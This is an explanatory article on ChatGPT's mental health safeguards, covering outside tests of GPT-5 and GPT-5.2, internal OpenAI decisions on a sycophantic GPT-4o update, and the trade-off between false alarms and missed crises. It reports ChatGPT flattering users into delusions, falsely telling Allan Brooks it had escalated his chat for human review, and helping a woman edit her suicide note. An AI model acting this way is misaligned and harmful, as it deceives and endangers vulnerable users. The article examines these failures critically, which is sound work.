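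GPT-5.2 did well when the danger was obvious, almost never directly answering the suicide questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. All three OpenAI models also scored close to 100 percent on two older tests, one of clearly unsafe requests and one of repeated attempts to get around a refusal. But on the next most dangerous group of suicide questions, GPT-5.2 answered directly 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent for GPT-5.

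Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that did better than every OpenAI model on these prompts. They have an obvious interest in that result, but less reason to favor one OpenAI model over another. A bigger problem is that Stamatis and colleagues found GPT-5 harmful 12 to 31 percent of the time without the excuse, while the campaign group's count comes to 53 percent. The two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-5 or defined "harmful" differently. Neither percentage is reliable enough to apply to ChatGPT's real users.

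### What The New York Times learned from employees

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a November 2025 New York Times investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

The first warnings came before ChatGPT. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many people fell in love with the characters they had created. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues thought adults should be free to use an app like Replika. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told reporters that some of the harm to users "was not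 only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month as they used it daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't prove ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may use it more, but OpenAI could use the finding to decide which users to watch.

In March 2025, ten months before he replied to Musk, Altman received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. He asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put this new behavior "on our radar".

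The next month, OpenAI was choosing an update for GPT-4o. Users in its tests preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too quick to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25, and decided to withdraw it two days later after users complained about its flattery. The company found that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked.

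OpenAI then went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman's comments at the time implied that GG was also too sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. HH can't have influenced Adam Raine, who died two weeks before its release, but GG may have. OpenAI was still working on a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

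OpenAI was slower to look for the people affected. In the first measurement the newspaper describes, the safety team analyzed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August, about five months after the emails. By November, the reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

GPT-5 was less validating, and some users felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by year's end. The investigation does not report that anyone removed a safeguard to reach that goal, and GPT-5.2 handled delusions better than the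 model Turley was worried about. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them.

### A million words with Allan Brooks

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied one of those crises in detail. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted 300 hours. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that the transcripts contain more than a million words, more than all seven Harry Potter books combined.

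When Brooks realized what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later said that the chat was "marked for human review" as a serious incident. It had made this up, since it could neither request a human review nor see whether an automatic system had flagged anything. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who knew how these systems worked, asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability since he left. The company confirmed that it had not.

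Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the severe psychological effect on him. They replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. When he objected, they sent a general message about AI errors, and his third attempt was also unsuccessful. His experience may not have been unusual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a lack of response when the center's researchers reported harmful answers.

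Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The flags reported in the Raine case were mostly for what the teenager wrote, but these were for ChatGPT validating the user too much, which could reveal a developing delusion even if he never mentioned suicide. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His analysis shows that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem, but not that anyone at the company saw a warning while Brooks was still talking to ChatGPT.

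OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. A spokesperson said the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, with referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and encouragement to take breaks. The tests of GPT-5.2 support the claim that responses improved. The spokesperson did not say why support staff had misunderstood Brooks's messages or whether OpenAI now acted on signals like the ones Adler found.

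### Comparing the results with OpenAI's figures

| Subject and model | OpenAI's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, GPT-5 before October 2025 | About 25% of hard-test answers passed | It helped build Lee's delusion (Nicholls and colleagues) |
| Delusions, GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% passed | Risk score of 0.12 out of 3 (Nicholls and colleagues) |
| Attachment and flattery, GPT-5 in October 2025 | 98.6% passed on emotional reliance | Nearly one flattering remark per turn (Kirgis and colleagues) |
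| Self-harm, GPT-5.2 | 2.4% to 8% of answers forbidden in simulated conversations | 29% of answers harmful (Stamatis and colleagues) |

Outside researchers' results on delusions agree well with those of OpenAI's clinicians and show an even larger improvement over GPT-4o. The clinicians counted 39 percent fewer undesired answers about mental health from October's model, while the Princeton team led by Kirgis found about two-thirds less bad behavior on the website. The outside tests used long conversations, where GPT-4o performed worst, and this probably explains some of the difference.

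The disagreement about flattery is mostly about definitions. OpenAI's test of emotional reliance measures unhealthy attachment, and a model can praise all of a user's ideas without encouraging him to give up his friends. Such praise may be harmless for most people, but it was part of what went wrong for Brooks.

The gap on self-harm is harder to explain. OpenAI grades whether an answer breaks its policy, which allows some limited answers that a campaign group would call harmful. Stamatis and colleagues also used the API, without the classifiers that might have blocked an answer in ChatGPT. These differences could account for much of the gap, but nobody has published both sets of grades for the same answers. In both sources' results, GPT-5.2 was safer than GPT-5.1.

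Clearer grading rules would help graders agree. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly one answer in four, but Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got more consistent ratings with a detailed form in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, 30 of them with GPT-5, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An AI grader using the same form scored 0.81 for agreement with the clinicians' consensus. This makes OpenAI's use of automated graders easier to defend, provided their rules are sound.

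Outsiders have little data to compare with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports a prevalence of 0.013 percent in an American hospital system's records and describes the two figures as converging. But the resemblance may be a coincidence, because the hospital study counted patients with a psychosis diagnosis whose records mentioned that AI had made their symptoms worse, while OpenAI counted users whose messages looked worrying, whatever the cause.

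Both tests of GPT-5.2 used the API instead of the ChatGPT website. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. API tests may therefore exaggerate the difference between the old and new models. They also leave out routing, which outsiders had no way to test automatically on a large scale, so it is unclear how often a subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o in January got an answer from a safer model.

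## Do protection and usefulness really pull against each other?

Protection and usefulness conflict for some safeguards, but much less for others. People in a crisis are such a small share of ChatGPT's users that even a very accurate detector would flag more people by mistake than correctly, so a drastic response to every flag would affect millions who didn't need it. But adding a crisis number to an answer barely inconveniences them. In several of OpenAI's decisions, safety seems to have competed with growth more than with usefulness.

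### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Altman had good reason to think people would resent safeguards. In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of their English-language posts from nine days that month. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow". A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

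The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate in public, so the posts don't show how many users felt this way. But the feeling was not limited to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and begged for the option to choose the earlier model again.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but in late September it began routing some of their emotional messages to other models, a safeguard that gave the protesters a new grievance. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users demanded access to the model but also complained about changes in how it behaved and about how OpenAI managed it. Some OpenAI staff had little sympathy. Wu quotes a post by an employee known as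 roon, who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon."

It is harder to say whether these users had lost something useful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, rejects in its title the common complaint that the newer models had become cold. It suggests that the protest was grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgment that the model had become less capable. That may be true of many protesters, but it doesn't fit the people in Lai's sample who had built their work around GPT-4o.

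The protests also complicate Altman's argument. He tends to describe two groups, a few fragile users who need protection and a much larger number whom the safeguards inconvenience. But some of the people who objected most strongly to losing GPT-4o were emotionally attached to it, which OpenAI considers a possible risk. The warmth they valued may also have been dangerous for them, so the conflict Altman described could exist within a single person.

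### How Altman had put it before

Altman made the argument most directly on October 14, 2025, three months before his reply to Musk. He wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes his admission that this had made the chatbot "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental health problems. He said that OpenAI had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. ChatGPT would have more personality and, around December, would offer erotica to verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025).

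Altman combined two different losses in the phrase "useful/enjoyable". A nurse who can't get an answer about a dangerous dose has lost something useful, while a user whose chatbot no longer calls every idea brilliant may have lost only something enjoyable, and perhaps bad for him. Altman gave no example of either loss and didn't say how many people had complained.

Altman was also optimistic in saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate" the "serious mental health issues". Thirteen days later, OpenAI published test results showing that the retrained default model still gave unsatisfactory answers in about one in twelve of the hard mental health conversations. That was a great improvement, and he hadn't claimed the issues were solved, but it was an odd moment to announce that restrictions could be relaxed in most cases.

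Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, responded by asking whether these restrictions were "why it has been recommending kids harm and kill themselves", Sherwood News reported. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children away from erotica. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman also promised to treat users in a mental health crisis differently and to help the rest pursue their goals "without being paternalistic".

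That promise depends on being able to tell the two groups apart.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose OpenAI had a detector that was right 99 percent of the time, both for users at risk of suicide and for everyone else. This is a hypothetical figure. If all of the 0.15 percent of weekly users whom OpenAI counted as possibly suicidal (1.2 million out of 800 million) really were at risk, one week would look like this:

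| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,200,000 | 798,800,000 |
| Flagged | 1,188,000 | 7,988,000 |
| Not flagged | 12,000 | 790,812,000 |

The detector finds nearly everyone at risk, but it also flags about 8 million other people. Only about 13 percent of its flags are correct:

1,188,000 ÷ (1,188,000 + 7,988,000) ≈ 13 percent

This is the strongest form of Altman's argument, because even a conscientious company with an excellent detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

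OpenAI could make the detector more cautious about flagging people. Suppose it then wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the people who were not at risk, but found only 80 percent of those who were. False alarms would drop from 8 million to about 800,000, and more than half of the flags would be correct. But the detector would miss 240,000 people at risk instead of 12,000. With a given detector, OpenAI can reduce false alarms only by missing more people at risk, and in that sense protection and usefulness do pull against each other.

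How much mistaken flags matter depends on what happens after a flag. At 99 percent accuracy, there are 6.7 mistaken flags for every correct one, so a response is worth making if it helps a person at risk at least 6.7 times as much as it harms a person flagged by mistake.

A line with a crisis number easily passes this test. Someone who doesn't need it loses a few seconds, though a person who sees it every day may start to find it insulting or learn to avoid the words that trigger it. Moving the conversation to a safer model is more disruptive, because the voice of a novelist's story may change halfway through a scene, but for many people the disruption is still minor.

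Refusing to answer at all is harder to justify. It could deny millions of people a week an answer they had a good reason to want, including nurses, crime writers and people grieving for someone who died by suicide. It may also do little for the person at risk, who can look elsewhere and may feel rejected. Refusing only the dangerous details, as OpenAI has trained its newer models to do, is much easier to defend.

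Calling the police or a relative after every flag would be indefensible. Eight million people would have a private conversation exposed by mistake every week, and some would face a police visit they didn't need. If a person checked each case first, most of these errors would be prevented, but at one minute per case this would take about 3,800 full-time reviewers, far more than the tiny team the Pulitzer Center described.

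The calculation is less discouraging if OpenAI doesn't have to rely on a single flag. A second check, also 99 percent accurate, would leave about 1.18 million correct flags and only 80,000 mistaken ones, so 94 percent would be correct. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is too generous, because a convincing suicidal character in a novel could trigger both. But the second check could be ChatGPT asking the user whether he is thinking about suicide. A user who is only writing a novel can say so in one sentence. People at risk may lie, but some will tell the truth.

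### Protecting people without finding them

Some safeguards don't require OpenAI to identify anyone. Altman had written on X that ChatGPT could cause serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Clinicians thought this might understate the danger, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which reposted part of The New York Times' investigation. They said people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant approval. Studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to such thinking.

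That would be 40 to 120 million of 800 million users. Most of them will never have a delusion about ChatGPT, and it would be absurd to route them all to a special model or send them a hotline number. A default model that doesn't endorse delusions would protect them without OpenAI having to identify them. It would also help people who want an honest opinion of their business plan. In this case the same model would mostly serve both protection and usefulness, although GPT-5's reception suggests that some users would enjoy it less.

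The safety summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to another also seem to do ordinary users little harm. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them. This is the best published evidence on how a safeguard affects the people who don't need it, but the test was internal, and an average can hide real harm to a small group. For example, a horror writer whose old stories ended up in a summary as evidence of violent intent might strongly prefer answers without it.

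Break reminders interfered even less with ChatGPT's usefulness, but OpenAI took months to adopt them. The employees cited in the New York Times article on the MIT Media Lab's website recalled doubts about the study behind the idea, not concern that a pop-up would make ChatGPT worse.

Altman could correctly reply that the easy measures don't settle the hard cases. Even with a sensible default model and a reminder to take a break, OpenAI still has to decide what ChatGPT should tell a stranger who asks how much of a drug is fatal. But his argument only justifies holding back measures that make ChatGPT less useful, so it doesn't explain why a company would be slow to introduce the easy ones.

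### Usefulness or growth?

A company may also hesitate over a safeguard because people would use its product less. The New York Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o that test users came back to more often, and that the company later worried that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with people. It had commercial reasons to worry. It missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in 2026, and it was struggling with subscriber cancellations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

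In August 2025, Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that OpenAI was sometimes "tempted" to do short-term things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal. He said he was proud of how little such things distracted the company, and gave the example that it had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT.

Growth and usefulness can go together, since people often return to a product because it helps them. To separate the two, OpenAI could ask people some months later whether they were glad they had spent time with ChatGPT, and compare the answers from users who had different safeguards. If a safeguard led people to use ChatGPT less but left them no less satisfied with it in hindsight, it would have reduced OpenAI's growth somewhat without making ChatGPT much less useful. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison like this.

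Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues more bluntly that by launching ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI admitted that it knows its chatbot is harmful, can turn off the harmful features, and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The argument has some merit. If it is good for a 17-year-old that ChatGPT doesn't claim to have feelings for him, it is hard to see why an 18-year-old needs the opposite. But other limits in the teen version, such as those on violent role-play, would take away things that many adults reasonably want. Elgan also assumes that the restrictions work. He wrote on the day of the launch, and over the following weeks outside testers found that much of ChatGPT's behavior had hardly changed in the teen version.

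### Complaints from both sides

In January, Altman answered Musk partly by pointing out that Musk had complained about ChatGPT being both too strict and too lax. Companies and broadcasters often use this defense, which is weaker than it sounds. Opposite complaints may mean that the balance is right, but the product may also be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

The hypothetical detector produces this result, wrongly flagging 8 million people and missing 12,000 in one week. A user who gets a hotline number in reply to a poem has a fair complaint, and so does the family of someone the detector missed. If OpenAI built a better detector, both groups would shrink. Complaints from both sides could therefore mean that OpenAI has a poor detector, which it can improve, rather than that it has reached an unavoidable compromise.

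The number of complaints is no guide either. People annoyed by a safeguard can complain on X immediately, as they did in tens of thousands of #keep4o posts. When safeguards are too weak, the harm usually becomes public only if a relative finds the conversations, often months later. A company that tried to keep the numbers of both kinds of complaint equal would probably protect users too little.

### The plan for adult content

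OpenAI's plan to allow erotica is a useful test of Altman's argument because he presented it as a freedom adults would gain once the company had dealt with the risks. Rivals including Musk's xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit chatbots, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. OpenAI also stood to make money from erotica, since sexual content had been a top draw for AI tools from early on (Fortune, 2025).

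The announcement surprised OpenAI's employees, according to The Decoder's summary of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. It was especially awkward because the company had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on well-being only hours earlier. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the members would help define healthy interactions with AI, but it also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

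The council discussed the plan in January 2026, the month of Altman's reply to Musk, and unanimously opposed it. Its members argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after bonding intensely with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead with the plan.

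Employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material, and sexual conversations replacing real relationships. OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes that involved children or a lack of consent. The company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, soon after she objected to the plan, TechRadar reported. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited a discrimination allegation against her, which she called "absolutely false".

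The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March OpenAI postponed it again to focus on work that mattered to more users. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults", but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Futurism took the Journal's report to mean that the feature might be only about a month away.

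OpenAI put its planned erotic chatbot feature on hold indefinitely in the last week of March. The company wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Staff had asked how the feature, known internally as "Citron mode", fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought it offered too little profit for the possible damage to the company's reputation. OpenAI was also dropping side projects. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counted this as the company's third major product reversal in a week, after it shut down its video app Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*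 (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

Part of this story supports Altman's view that protection and usefulness can conflict. Adults who wanted erotica had a legitimate claim, and OpenAI couldn't satisfy it without some risk to teenagers. Its age prediction had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. Requiring identity documents from everyone would have reduced that risk, but it would also have given adults less privacy.

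The order of events is less flattering to OpenAI, because Altman promised the feature before the company had an age check that could support it, and the company kept to the plan after its own advisers unanimously opposed it. Their first objection, about emotional dependence, applied to adults too, so even a perfect age check would not have resolved it. OpenAI eventually gave user protection as a reason for stopping, but investors' doubts and the wish to drop side projects also favored stopping. Outsiders cannot tell whether concern for vulnerable users would have been enough by itself.

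There is also little sign that ChatGPT became less useful without erotica. Its user numbers kept growing after OpenAI shelved its plan to allow it. Some people who wanted the feature may have gone elsewhere, but most users evidently managed without it.

### "Experts also aren't sure what to do"

Altman returned to the subject in a Vanity Fair interview published in early October 2026. The magazine's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked whether he knew of Laura Reiley, and Altman said he didn't. Guiducci began to explain that Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. An OpenAI publicist interrupted to say that they had two minutes left and she would like to talk about the future, according to TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026).

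Altman called these "some of the hardest questions that we face" and said that OpenAI relied on expert opinion as much as it could, "but experts also aren't sure what to do". He said some people turn to AI because they aren't comfortable with a human therapist, and that there are good and bad versions of that. Asked about giving researchers access to such conversations, he first said "probably not without their consent", then corrected himself by dropping the "probably".

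His position had changed in a year. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious problems, in January he called the task "genuinely hard", and now he said that even the experts didn't know the answer. The later statements are more modest and probably more accurate, and they make his confidence in October 2025 look premature.

Reiley replied in an essay in the same magazine on October 9. "It's the wrong answer," she wrote, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. She called Altman's remark about experts "either disingenuous or misinformed", because researchers had been saying "loud and clear" that they needed data from users' conversations with chatbots. She found his concern for privacy "a little rich" from an industry that makes money from personal information. TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother*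 (2026) adds that she would gladly hand over Sophie's chats if they helped explain what moves a person from vague thoughts of suicide to a plan.

Altman has some evidence on his side, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted disagreed about roughly one answer in four, though they usually agreed. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie had hidden her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, so it is hard to know what a chatbot should have said to make her confide in one of them. It is much easier to know that ChatGPT should not have helped her edit her suicide note, as it did, and uncertainty about how to get her to confide in someone does not excuse that help.

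Reiley also asked ChatGPT to judge its own conduct, and it replied that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted. The reply is poor evidence, because she had first given it the manuscript of her book about Sophie, and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

Both of them have a point about privacy. People tell ChatGPT things that they would tell nobody else, and many would stop if they thought that strangers might read them after their death. But Altman's condition was consent, and some people have already volunteered their chats to researchers after a delusional episode. OpenAI could ask its users whether they would allow the same, including after their death. It could also let outside researchers propose questions, run the analysis itself, and publish the totals without releasing any conversations.

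Reiley already has Sophie's chats and doesn't need OpenAI's permission to share them. But she can't compare them with the chats of the many other people who wrote similar things to ChatGPT and did not kill themselves. Only OpenAI has those conversations, and without them researchers will find it difficult to learn which answers help.
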